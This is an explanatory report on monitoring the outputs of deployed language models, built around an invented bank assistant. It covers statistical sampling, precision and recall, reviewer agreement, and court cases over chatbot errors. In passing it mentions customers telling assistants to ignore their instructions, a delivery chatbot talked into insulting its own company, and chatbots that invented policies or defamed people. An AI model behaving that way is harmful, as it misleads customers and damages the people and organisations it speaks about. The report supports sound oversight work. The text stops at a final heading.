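# Monitoring the outputs of deployed language models for legal, privacy and reputational failures

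## What is monitored, and the terms used to measure it

Output monitoring means checking what a language model writes after an organisation has deployed it. A language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece. Companies and public bodies use these programs to answer customers, summarise files and draft letters. Some of this text breaks the law, exposes personal data or embarrasses the organisation. Because staff cannot read it all, organisations use software to check most of it, have people read a small part, and use statistics to estimate how often failures occur.

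The example here is an invented bank whose website assistant produces 1,000,000 outputs a month. An output is one response of the model, including any action it takes through a tool, such as blocking a lost card. A failure is an output that breaks a written rule the bank has set on legal, privacy or reputational grounds. For example, the assistant might misstate the cost of a loan, tell one customer another's balance, or insult someone who complains. Of the million outputs, 1,000 are failures. A real bank would not know that number, and much of the work of monitoring is estimating it.

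### How an output comes about

Suppose a bank customer asks whether she can pay off her loan early. The bank's software assembles one long text for the model, starting with instructions that staff wrote in advance and the customer normally doesn't see: be polite, give no investment advice, quote fees only from the published schedule. The software then adds documents retrieved by a search program, such as the page on early repayment, followed by the conversation, which ends with the customer's question. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

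Any of these can cause a failure. For example, if the page on early repayment is out of date, the model gives the customer the wrong fee even when it follows its instructions perfectly.

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes how a model picks each token as a weighted random choice, controlled by a setting called the temperature. At temperature zero the model should always pick the likeliest token, so the same text should always produce the same answer, but in practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports a test in which an open model, Qwen3-235B, received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The texts differed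 because of the load on the server. A server processes several people's requests together, and the number of requests changes the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding. With software that fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical, though in a separate speed test the fix increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

Rounding of this kind matters most when no single token is clearly the most likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8. Some deployers cannot reduce the randomness because, according to *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro offer no temperature control. So the bank cannot recover the answer a customer read by asking the model the same question again, and a test before launch shows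 only some of the answers customers may get.

However, some failures are not due to chance and recur each time the question is asked. *Preference Reasoning* also tested two other models on 60 comparisons in which the given facts did not settle which option was preferred. The correct response was to decline to choose, but neither model ever did, at temperature one or zero.

### What a log holds

A log is the stored record of a prompt, the output and the circumstances in which the model produced it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard still in development, lists the fields for one call to a model, including the model the software requested, the model that answered, the temperature, a conversation identifier and the number of input and output tokens. Companion records cover document searches and tool calls. A wider list of fields, OpenTelemetry's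 *Gen AI*, includes evaluation labels, so the bank can store the result of a check with the output it concerns.

Software that follows the OpenTelemetry standard should leave out instructions, prompts and outputs unless the deployer opts in, because they are bulky and often sensitive. A bank that never changed this setting would end the month with records of a million calls but no text to check. Where volume or sensitivity is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the log.

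The bank also has to keep old versions of the documents the model retrieves, because the standard's minimum record for each one is an identifier and a relevance score, without the text. If the model gives a wrong answer based on an error in the bank's page on early repayment, and the bank later corrects the page, the identifier will lead a reviewer to the corrected version. The wrong answer will then look like something the model made up.

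### Who can see what

The developer (here, an AI company) built the model, the deployer (the bank) puts it to use, and the user (the customer) types to it. A deployment is one use of a model, with its own instructions, data sources and audience. A large bank may have many deployments.

The customer sees only her own conversation, so she can complain about a wrong fee but cannot know whether other customers received the same one. The bank can see every prompt, document, output and tool call that passes through its systems, if it records them. AWS advises users of Amazon Bedrock, its cloud service that offers models from many developers, to turn on logging of model inputs and outputs. The bank usually knows little about how the developer trained the model or on what data.

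How much a developer sees depends on the contract, the model and the cloud service. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company stores no conversation content by default, but its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, require 30 days' retention unless the customer has a special arrangement. Anthropic may keep conversations for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag them, even under a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI offers arrangements that keep nearly all customer content out of its abuse-monitoring logs. On Bedrock, AWS gives developers no access to customers' prompts and outputs, but certain models require a setting that lets AWS share them.

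Deployers have been gaining control over monitoring. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that regulated businesses, including banks, had objected to the 30-day data retention rule. Anthropic responded with a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud and lets the customer decide who reviews flagged activity. The developer checks for misuse such as fraud and cyberattacks. It is unlikely to notice when a bank's assistant misstates the repayment fee, so the bank has to check for such errors itself.

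The EU AI Act divides these roles a little differently. In its definitions, which Germany's Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, a "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. A bank that commissions an assistant and puts its own brand on it could be both. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) treats it as unsettled how much control over outsourced development makes a company a provider, and calls for careful analysis.

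### NIST's definition and categories

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It defines the post-deployment period as the time after a system enters "at least partial working operation", which includes a pilot in two branches. It defines monitoring as any type of measurement, continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. A clerk who reads 200 outputs a month is therefore monitoring, and so is a program that checks all one million. The term covers only the system and the components it interacts with directly, not wider matters such as economic trends.

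The survey draws on three workshops held in 2025 and on 87 papers. It sorts its findings into six categories, shown here with an example of each from the bank.

| Category | Guiding question | For the bank assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Are answers about mortgages still right after a model update? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Do replies arrive within a few seconds at busy hours? |
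| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Do customers understand the answer and know that a machine wrote it? |
| Security | Does it withstand attack and misuse? | Can a stranger talk it into revealing an account? |
| Compliance | Does it keep to laws, standards and guidelines? | Does a loan quotation contain what the law requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Does it nudge thousands of customers into debt? |

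Legal and privacy failures belong mainly under compliance. Reputational failures have no category of their own. An insulting but lawful reply could count under human factors, but a bank with a written rule against insulting customers can treat it as a compliance matter, because one of the remarks Rao and colleagues chose to illustrate compliance is about following internal policies on acceptable use. A leaked account balance may also be a security problem. The survey acknowledges that the categories overlap.

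Compliance and operational monitoring drew a smaller share of the comments than the other categories, both in the workshops and in the papers. This is weak evidence about their importance, because more than half of the 157 people at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers, about twice the number of deployers. A group of compliance officers might have raised different topics.

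In the survey comments on functionality, people mostly wanted better methods for measuring targets they could already name. For compliance, deciding what to monitor was harder than working out how, partly because the rules are complex and differ from country to country. Working out how is still difficult, as the bank's figures show. Obstacles reported across the categories included cost, privacy and a shortage of qualified staff.

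### The bank assistant in numbers

The bank runs a judge over every output. A judge is a language model that labels outputs as failures or not against a written rule, and an output that it marks as a possible failure is a flagged output. This judge flags 90% of the failures and, by mistake, 1% of the acceptable outputs. A month then looks like this:

| | Failures | Acceptable outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
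| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The *failure rate* is the share of all outputs in a period that are failures: 1,000 out of 1,000,000, or 0.1%.

*Recall* is the share of true failures that a check flags. The judge flags 900 of the 1,000, which is 90%, and misses 100.

The *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable outputs that a check wrongly flags: 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%.

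*Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are true failures. Here it is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8.3%. The judge has 90% recall, yet about eleven in twelve of its flags are wrong, because acceptable outputs outnumber failures by 999 to 1. The judge flags only 1% of the acceptable outputs, but that is 9,990 outputs, compared with the 900 failures it catches. If 1% of outputs were failures, the same judge would flag 9,000 failures and 9,900 acceptable outputs, and its precision would be 48%. Precision therefore depends on the deployment as well as the judge, so a vendor's figure may not apply at the bank.

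A *confidence interval* is a range that shows how far an estimate from a sample may be from the true value. Suppose staff pick 10,000 outputs at random, read them without error and find 10 failures. Their best estimate is 0.1%, but another 10,000 might have contained 6 failures, or 15. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repeated samples, produces a range containing the true rate at least 95% of the time. For 10 failures in 10,000, the standard exact method gives roughly 0.05% to 0.18%, or between about 480 and 1,840 failures a month. Reading four times as many outputs and finding 40 failures would about halve the width of the range, to 0.07% to 0.14%. The interval accounts only for chance in which outputs were picked, so if the readers overlook failures, it will be too low and nothing in it will show the error.

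### Three purposes

The bank may want to stop a bad output before the customer sees it, find and correct past failures, or measure how often failures happen, and one tool rarely does all three well.

A check that blocks outputs has to run while the customer waits. If the bank blocked every output the judge flags, it would block 900 failures and 9,990 good answers. Most banks would want a faster check with far fewer false positives, even if it missed more failures.

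A search for past failures can run overnight. The bank needs to know which customers received a wrong fee so that it can write to them, and a false positive takes some of a reviewer's time without the customer noticing. High recall therefore matters more here, and it may be acceptable to review 10,890 flagged outputs to find 900 failures. A judge that gives a score can sometimes serve both purposes, with a strict cut-off for blocking and a looser one for review.

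To measure the failure rate, the bank needs to select outputs at random, with known probabilities. The random sample of 10,000 gives a fair estimate, but it prevents no failures and finds only about 10 of the month's 1,000. Counting the judge's flags can't replace the sample, because 10,890 flags would imply a failure rate of 1.09%, eleven times the true one. The flag count is also a poor guide to change. If failures doubled to 2,000, flags would rise only 8%, to 11,780, and the bank could easily mistake that for an ordinary busy month.

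If the bank blocked every flagged output, it would have two failure rates to measure. The model would still produce 1,000 failures a month, a rate of 0.1%, but customers would receive only 100 of them among 989,110 replies, a rate of 0.01%. To calculate both rates, the bank has to log the outputs it blocks as well as those it sends.

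## Deciding which outputs count as failures

The bank assistant's 1,000 monthly failures count as failures only because the bank has rules against them. Without a rule against invented refund terms, nobody would count an answer that promises a refund the bank does not give, even if the bank later has to pay. A rule against "unhelpful" answers might raise the total to 50,000, and that total would depend heavily on who counted. The bank needs rules that cover the outputs likely to cause real trouble and that two reviewers would apply in the same way. Court cases and complaints show some of what has caused trouble so far.

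### Legal failures

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt spent $1,630.36 on two flights, applied within a week, and then learned from staff that the airline did not accept such claims. Almost three months after Moffatt applied, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

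In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for its chatbot's answers and that the correct information was on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it was, so it may not have been a language model.

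A German court came to a similar conclusion about Aesthetify, a company that offers beauty treatments. In April 2025 its website chatbot described the two doctors who run the company as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which they are not. In response to two more questions, the chatbot gave two more specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany. A consumer association sent a formal complaint a week later. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction and a keyword filter. It argued in court that the chatbot worked autonomously and had learned only from accurate texts. On 12 May 2026, as the law firm Härting reports in *A chatbot gone astray*, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the answers as the company's own conduct. The judges took how easily Aesthetify had fixed the chatbot as evidence that the company controlled it.

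Another law firm, DLA Piper, suggests in *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) that courts may be moving towards strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for what chatbots write on companies' own websites. Two cases are weak evidence for that. One was decided by a small-claims tribunal, which found the airline at fault for failing to take reasonable care, and the other was under appeal in June 2026. But some lawmakers and regulators take a similar position. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. New Zealand's Commerce Commission issued guidance in November 2026. According to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026), a business can be responsible under that guidance if its chatbot promises a refund policy the business does not offer.

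Moffatt had to prove that he relied on the answer and suffered a loss, but the German association did not have to show that any patient had been misled. The bank should therefore count a false statement as a failure whether or not a customer acted on it. The cause should not matter either, so a wrong fee is a failure whether the model invented it or copied it from an outdated page.

Defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation, can harm people who never used the system. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it places above search results, falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor, over its sales practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that the contractor's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024 and that former customers told them what they had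 read on Google. Wolf River sued in March 2025 and put its losses at $110 million to $210 million. It alleged in its complaint that none of the pages Google cited contained the accusation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that a federal judge sent the case back to state court in January 2026 because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. That ruling did not decide whether the statements were defamatory.

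A Munich court went further and held Google directly liable for a false AI-generated search overview (LG München I, 2026). In January 2026, a publishing house found that Google's autocomplete suggested searching for its name with the word "scam", and that this search produced an overview linking it to dubious business practices. Google's system had confused it with other firms. The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form. Three weeks later, it asked for more information. The court issued an interim injunction on 28 May. It classed the overview as Google's own content, so Google could not use the legal protection that search engines have for other people's material. Google plans to appeal, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*.

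Other defamation claims have had mixed results. The musician Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario over an overview that, he says, falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. He learned of it when a First Nation cancelled his concert, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck's claim over Google's Bard chatbot proceed, but has not decided whether Google defamed him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In an early American case, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false account of a lawsuit, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* recounts. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because it had warned users about errors and the journalist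 had not believed the text.

There is less case law on unlicensed advice. DLA Piper mentions American suits alleging that chatbots practised medicine or law without a licence. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a related claim, in which the pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. For the bank, the most likely failure of this kind is an assistant recommending a particular fund to a particular customer, which in many countries only an authorised adviser may do.

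The German music-rights society GEMA found that simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of well-known songs. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI, rather than the user, responsible for those outputs.

Discrimination is harder to find in a single output. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American case about software that screens job applications, the plaintiff had received more than 100 rejections. In May 2025, a federal judge let other applicants over 40 join the age-discrimination claim, without deciding whether the software discriminated.

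### Privacy and reputational failures

An output can breach privacy by revealing something true about a person or by stating something false. In March 2023 a fault in the software around ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, although the model was working normally. Users noticed, and Italy's data protection authority cited the leak when it temporarily blocked the service that month. A bank assistant could fail in the same way if its software attached the wrong customer's record to a prompt. The UK's data regulator has warned that companies remain responsible for personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously, as Hodge (2026) reports in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*.

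False statements about people can also breach data protection law, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be accurate. The privacy group noyb has cited this requirement in complaints against OpenAI, which are not findings of a breach. The first, filed in Austria in 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth for a public figure. The second, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a man who asked ChatGPT about himself and received a story in which he had murdered two of his sons, along with correct details about his family and home town. The Munich publisher could not have relied on the regulation, which does not protect companies.

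Reputational failures are lawful outputs that embarrass the organisation. For example, in January 2024 a customer who could not trace a parcel got the delivery company DPD's chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless the company was. He posted the conversation online, newspapers reported it, and DPD switched off the AI part of the service.

In every case where it is publicly known who noticed the failure, a customer, the person described, a rights holder or a consumer group noticed it, not the company running the model. This doesn't show that outsiders find most failures, because a company that finds an error and quietly fixes it leaves no judgment or news story behind. But the cases suggest that complaints from users aren't enough, because Wolf River and the Munich publisher were not Google's customers in these conversations. They found out by searching their own names or losing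 business.

### From a duty to a rule

Suppose the bank starts with "do not give misleading investment information", which reflects an actual regulatory duty. The US brokerage regulator FINRA applies its existing rules to AI-generated text, and chatbot answers can count as retail communications, according to a summary by the law firm Covington. But two careful reviewers could disagree about what "misleading" means. One might look only for false figures, while the other also objects to a cheerful tone.

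A statement about an investment might mislead by being false, too certain, one-sided or incomplete. The bank can begin by turning each of these into a yes-or-no question. The rule also needs a scope, such as any output that describes a particular investment product. The table gives one possible version of the rule, in which a single "yes" makes the output a failure.

| Test | Just acceptable | Just a failure | Severity | What the reviewer needs |
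|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a figure differ from the product sheet, apart from rounding to one decimal place? | "The fee is 0.5%" (sheet: 0.48%) | "The fee is 0.4%" (sheet: 0.48%) | Medium | The product sheet in force that day |
| Does the output present an uncertain return as certain? | "The fund has grown in most years, but it may fall" | "The fund grows steadily, so you will have more next year" | High | Any guarantee attached to the product |
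| Does it mention a gain without mentioning the risk of loss in the same output? | "It returned 6% last year, but you can lose money" | "It returned 6% last year" | Low | Only the output |
| Does it omit a condition that changes the answer to the customer's question? | "Yes, you can withdraw, with 90 days' notice" | "Yes, you can withdraw" | High | The question and the product sheet |

Reviewers learn much of what they need from the borderline examples. Everyone would reject "this fund will double your money", so including it would help them little. The two fee examples show how much rounding to allow, a question that would otherwise come up every week.

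Here, high severity means a customer could lose money by acting on the output. Medium means the output could mislead her, but she would see the correct information before committing herself. Low means the output breaks a wording requirement but is unlikely to affect her decision. The bank's lawyers might well draw these lines elsewhere. Reviewers should decide whether an output is a failure before rating its severity, or they may let small breaches through because they seem unimportant. They should also rate each output separately. If 400 customers get outputs with the same wrong fee, the bank needs to record 400 medium failures and also note that the overall problem is urgent.

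A recommendation to a particular customer belongs under a separate rule on unlicensed advice. The bank may not be allowed to tell a customer "You should buy this fund", even if the output is accurate. If an output breaks both rules, reviewers should record both breaches but count one failure, because the failure rate is the share of outputs that fail.

The bank can then have two reviewers separately label the same 200 outputs. These should include many suspected failures and borderline cases. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 200 would probably contain no failures, so two reviewers could agree perfectly by passing everything.

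Suppose both reviewers mark 40 outputs as failures and both pass 120. The first reviewer alone marks another 25, and the second alone marks 15. They agree on 160 of the 200, or 80%, but some of that is luck. The first marks 32.5% of the outputs and the second 27.5%, so if they had marked at random at those rates, they would have agreed 57.9% of the time:

(0.325 × 0.275) + (0.675 × 0.725) = 0.579

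A common measure called Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most that the reviewers could have achieved beyond it:

(0.80 − 0.579) / (1 − 0.579) = 0.53

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.53 could be much improved. The 40 disagreements are more useful than the kappa. Perhaps half of them concern answers in which the risk warning came two messages earlier, and adding "in the same output" to the third test would settle those. The bank should use new outputs after each rewrite, because reviewers will remember the answers to examples they have argued over.

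Reviewers also need a third option, "cannot tell". Without the product sheet, a reviewer can't know whether a fee of 0.4% is right. A reviewer who has to choose between "failure" and "acceptable" will probably pass a fluent answer, so the measured failure rate will leave out errors that the sheet would have revealed.

### Failures that do not show in the text

Many of the outputs in these cases looked normal. For example, PYMNTS points out in *Courts to Companies* (2026) that a made-up policy in a company's own support channel looks like a real one to the customer. A reviewer can find it only by comparing the answer with a source outside the text.

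A reviewer can check whether the retrieved documents support a factual claim and whether the claim is true. An output can pass one check and fail the other. For example, an answer that repeats outdated information from a retrieved page is supported by that page but is still wrong.

Support from sources can matter legally too. SKW Schwarz, in *KI Flash* (2026), contrasts the Munich ruling with one from Berlin four days later. The Berlin case concerned AI Overviews that listed cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. The overviews largely kept to the content of the search results and linked each statement to a result, and the court decided that Google had not itself used the perfume maker's trademarks. The Munich overview contained claims that were not in its sources. The cases involved different areas of law, so they don't establish a general rule that supported answers are safe. A bank would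 in any case have trouble defending statements about its own products this way.

To identify a privacy failure, the reviewer has to know who had logged in and whose record the software retrieved. "Your balance is £2,340" is a good answer if the balance belongs to the customer who asked, but a serious failure if it belongs to someone else. Reviewers also can't identify copied text from the output alone. They may admire a well-written paragraph without knowing that it comes from a newspaper, so the bank needs software that compares outputs with the protected works it can access.

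Some problems appear only across many outputs. Suppose customers in financial difficulty ask about overdraft charges, and the assistant mentions a fee waiver to 300 of 1,000 who write fluent English but only 200 of 1,000 who do not. Every answer may be polite and accurate. The gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 14, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two groups may have asked different questions. To test that, the bank can send the assistant pairs of prompts that are identical except for the quality of the English. It has to repeat each pair many times because the same prompt can produce different answers.

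This kind of disparity doesn't fit the definition of a failure as a single output that breaks a rule. A reviewer couldn't identify any one of the 800 answers without the waiver as the discriminatory one. The bank should report disparities separately from the failure rate, because a low failure rate is no evidence that the assistant treats groups of customers equally.

### Few broad rules or many narrow ones

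A broad rule such as "do not mislead customers" covers situations that nobody foresaw, but reviewers will apply it differently. A narrow rule is easier to apply but also easier to get around. Aesthetify's keyword filter, an extreme case of a narrow rule, stopped the false titles by suppressing the German word for a medical specialist. But a filter like that would block a true statement about an employed doctor who holds the title, and it would let through "leading plastic surgeons".

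Narrow rules also add false positives. Suppose the bank replaced its single check with 20, each with a false positive rate of 1%. If their errors were independent, about 18% of acceptable outputs would receive at least one wrong flag, or about 182,000 a month compared with 9,990 now. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each check would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%. In practice the errors would overlap more than this, so the total would be lower, but every new check could still add to it.

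Splitting failures by rule also makes the counts small. If 1,000 failures a month are spread over 20 rules, the average rule has 50, and a random sample of 10,000 outputs would contain about half a failure per rule on average. The bank could estimate its overall failure rate from such a sample but would learn almost nothing about most individual rules.

A reasonable compromise is a handful of broad rules for reporting, each with a few narrow tests underneath, as in the investment example. Reviewers also need a way to refer outputs that seem wrong but pass every test. A named person in the legal or compliance team decides those cases and records the reasons. If the same problem keeps coming back, it gets its own test. The bank should record the date each test is added, because a new test can raise the failure rate even if the assistant's answers stay the same.

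Reviewers are likely to agree least about reputational rules. They can settle a dispute about a fee by checking the product sheet, and one about a leaked balance by checking whose account it was. But to decide whether an output would embarrass the bank, they have to predict how other people would react, and they may have different people in mind. A joke about overdrafts might amuse one customer and humiliate another who has just lost her job. It may also look much worse when the bank is in the news for raising charges. Whether an output attracts publicity is also partly luck, so reviewers get little feedback on whether their predictions were right.

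Reviewers may also disagree about provocation. The DPD customer asked for the swearing and the poem, so one reviewer might think he got what he wanted, while another might think only of the harm a screenshot could do. The bank can settle this in advance by deciding that an insult counts as a failure even when the customer requests it. It can also set specific tests for swearing, insults and taking sides on political candidates. These tests should improve agreement, but they won't cover every lawful answer that could end up in a newspaper. For the rest, the bank has to rely on the judgement of the person who decides referred cases, and it should report those decisions separately, since another person might have decided them differently.

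## What manual review can and cannot catch

"Prompt review" can mean two jobs. Before launch, lawyers and compliance staff may read and approve the standing instructions that the software sends to the model with every question. After launch, reviewers may read logged prompts and outputs to look for failures. A bank that has only approved its instructions can truthfully say it reviews its prompts, even if nobody has read any of the model's answers to customers.

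### Why approved instructions do not settle the outputs

Having lawyers approve the instructions takes little time and is worth doing. The instructions may be only a few pages long, but they go into all 1,000,000 prompts a month, so one wrong fee in them could cause thousands of failures. However, the model's answers also depend on things the lawyers cannot approve in advance.

Manual review before launch can miss rare failures by chance. Suppose a bank's lawyers test its assistant with 100 typical questions before they sign off. At a failure rate of 0.1%, they would see no failure about 90% of the time. Real customers also do things that testers don't think of, such as pasting in letters from other banks, asking four questions at once or telling the assistant to ignore its instructions. The marketing team may edit the page on early repayment the day after the lawyers sign off, and the developer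 may later replace the model.

A medical assistant in India illustrates some of these problems. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn babies on WhatsApp in English, Hindi and Assamese. The team ran its main offline experiments with GPT-4-Turbo but launched the service in January 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and designed it so that they could switch to newer models. For emergencies, MATRI sends advice that experts wrote in advance. In the offline tests this advice existed only in English, so someone who asked in Hindi could get an English reply. An expert who reviewed the advice without seeing the question might not notice the problem.

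Reading customers' prompts without the outputs would not be enough either. In 450 test runs, MATRI classified the user as needing urgent care 263 times. A check on the question alone produced 103 of those classifications. The other 160 came from a second check, after the model had received the relevant medical guidance and written a reply.

### The cost of reading everything

If a reviewer needs two minutes to read a prompt and output, look up the product sheet and record a decision, reviewing the month's 1,000,000 outputs would take about 33,000 hours. That would require about 208 full-time staff, each working 160 hours a month.

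The two minutes are an assumption, and some reviewers work much faster. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites 600 to 800 items a day for social media moderators, or roughly 75 to 100 an hour, and uses 100 an hour in its own estimates for tweets. At that speed, the bank would need 63 staff. But tweets are short, and moderators don't have to check fees against a product sheet. The study's estimates are also based on three people reading each tweet independently, which is more than many platforms manage. With three readings of each output, the bank would need 188 staff even at the moderators' speed.

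One barrier the NIST survey lists is the difficulty of scaling human monitoring alongside rapid rollouts. Rao and colleagues describe problems that arise as a system gains users or locations. This is practitioners' opinion, not a measurement, but the bank's figures support it. If the bank opened the assistant to customers in two more countries and its volume tripled, reading everything would take 625 staff, some of whom would need to know other languages and laws.

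Reddit moderators also face more text than they can read, and older figures from the site suggest how much can be missed. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that in 2016 moderators removed about one in twenty comments that broke widely shared norms, and in 2020 about one in ten. Moderators may never have seen most of the comments they left up, so these figures don't measure how carefully they read.

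### What a small sample can show

The bank might instead read 500 outputs a month, chosen at random. This takes about 17 hours. On average the 500 will contain half a failure, and the chance that they contain none is

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

In 61% of months, the reviewers will find no failures, even though the assistant produces 1,000 a month. In another 30%, they will find exactly one, which gives an estimate of 2,000, twice the true number. If the true number doubled to 2,000, they would still find none in 37% of months.

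A clean sample does provide some information, and a short calculation called the rule of three shows how much. Let p be the failure rate and n the number of outputs read. If each output has a chance p of being a failure, the chance that none of the n is a failure is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

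When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

If the bank reads 500 outputs and finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 3/500, or 0.6%. It can say only that it probably has no more than 6,000 failures a month. To lower the limit to 0.1%, it would need to read 3,000 outputs without finding a failure. If the true rate were 0.1%, that would happen in only about one month in twenty.

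Estimating the rate precisely takes far more reading. Suppose the bank wants to know its failure rate to within 0.02 percentage points, so that it can tell 0.10% from 0.13%. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

n = 1.96² × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0002² ≈ 96,000

Reading these 96,000 outputs at two minutes each would occupy 20 full-time staff. The sample would hardly need to grow if the assistant produced ten million outputs instead of one million, so random sampling remains practical at higher volumes if the bank only wants one overall failure rate. But reviewers would find only about 96 of the month's failures. The bank can make better use of the same reading time by sampling some outputs more heavily than others, as a later section explains.

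### How reliable the readers are

These calculations assume that reviewers never make mistakes, but even experts often disagree. Three maternal-health experts rated 59 of MATRI's answers between them. Jha and colleagues measured their agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.45 for medical correctness, 0.37 for how well the answer suited the local language and culture, and only 0.14 for how well it communicated. These figures are rough because each pair of experts had only 8 to 39 answers in common. For correctness, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 depending on the pair.

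The experts' scores for correctness were usually close, differing by an average of 0.27 on a three-point scale. Even a small difference matters when the bank's reviewers decide whether an output is a failure, because it can change the decision in borderline cases. It would matter little if the team only wanted an average score. The experts' low agreement on communication suggests that reviewers may also disagree when they apply the bank's reputational rules.

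When failures are rare, reviewers can wrongly fail more outputs than they correctly fail. In a sample of 96,000 outputs with 96 real failures, wrongly failing one acceptable output in 200 would add about 480 false failures. A second person should therefore check every output that the first marks as a failure.

Adding more reviewers does not help much if they share the same blind spots. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compares how well different pools of reviewers protect people from online content that those people consider toxic. When one reviewer decided, women's protection was 4.5 points lower with a pool matched to Reddit's users than with a pool matched to the general population. When 20 reviewers voted, the gap was 4.7 points. For men, protection with one reviewer was 0.3 points higher with the Reddit-matched pool. Similarly, five lawyers at the bank's head office might all pass a reply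 that a customer in debt would find insulting.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for tools, a task modelled on baggage screening, missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock found a similar effect with email attacks in 2018. Each participant handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails were attacks. Attacks were most likely to succeed when they made up only 1% of the emails.

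The bank's failures are ten times rarer than that, so the effect is a concern. But neither experiment involved trained staff checking answers against written rules, so 30% is not an estimate for the bank. If its reviewers missed 30% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate from 500 clean readings would rise from 0.6% to about 0.86%, or 8,600 outputs a month. The bank can measure the share of failures its reviewers catch by secretly adding known failures to their queue, as long as it leaves these out of the failure count.

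The evidence on fatigue is less direct. In an experiment published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about a sixth of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that. Reading customers' questions is more varied than watching a clock, and reviewers can take breaks. The bank could use the known failures to check whether its reviewers miss more towards the end of a shift.

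Reviewers may also defer to a machine's suggestion. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. Reviewing bank chats differs from reading mammograms, but the bank can easily guard against this effect by hiding the judge's label until the reviewer has made a decision.

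### Whether skipping review leads to fines

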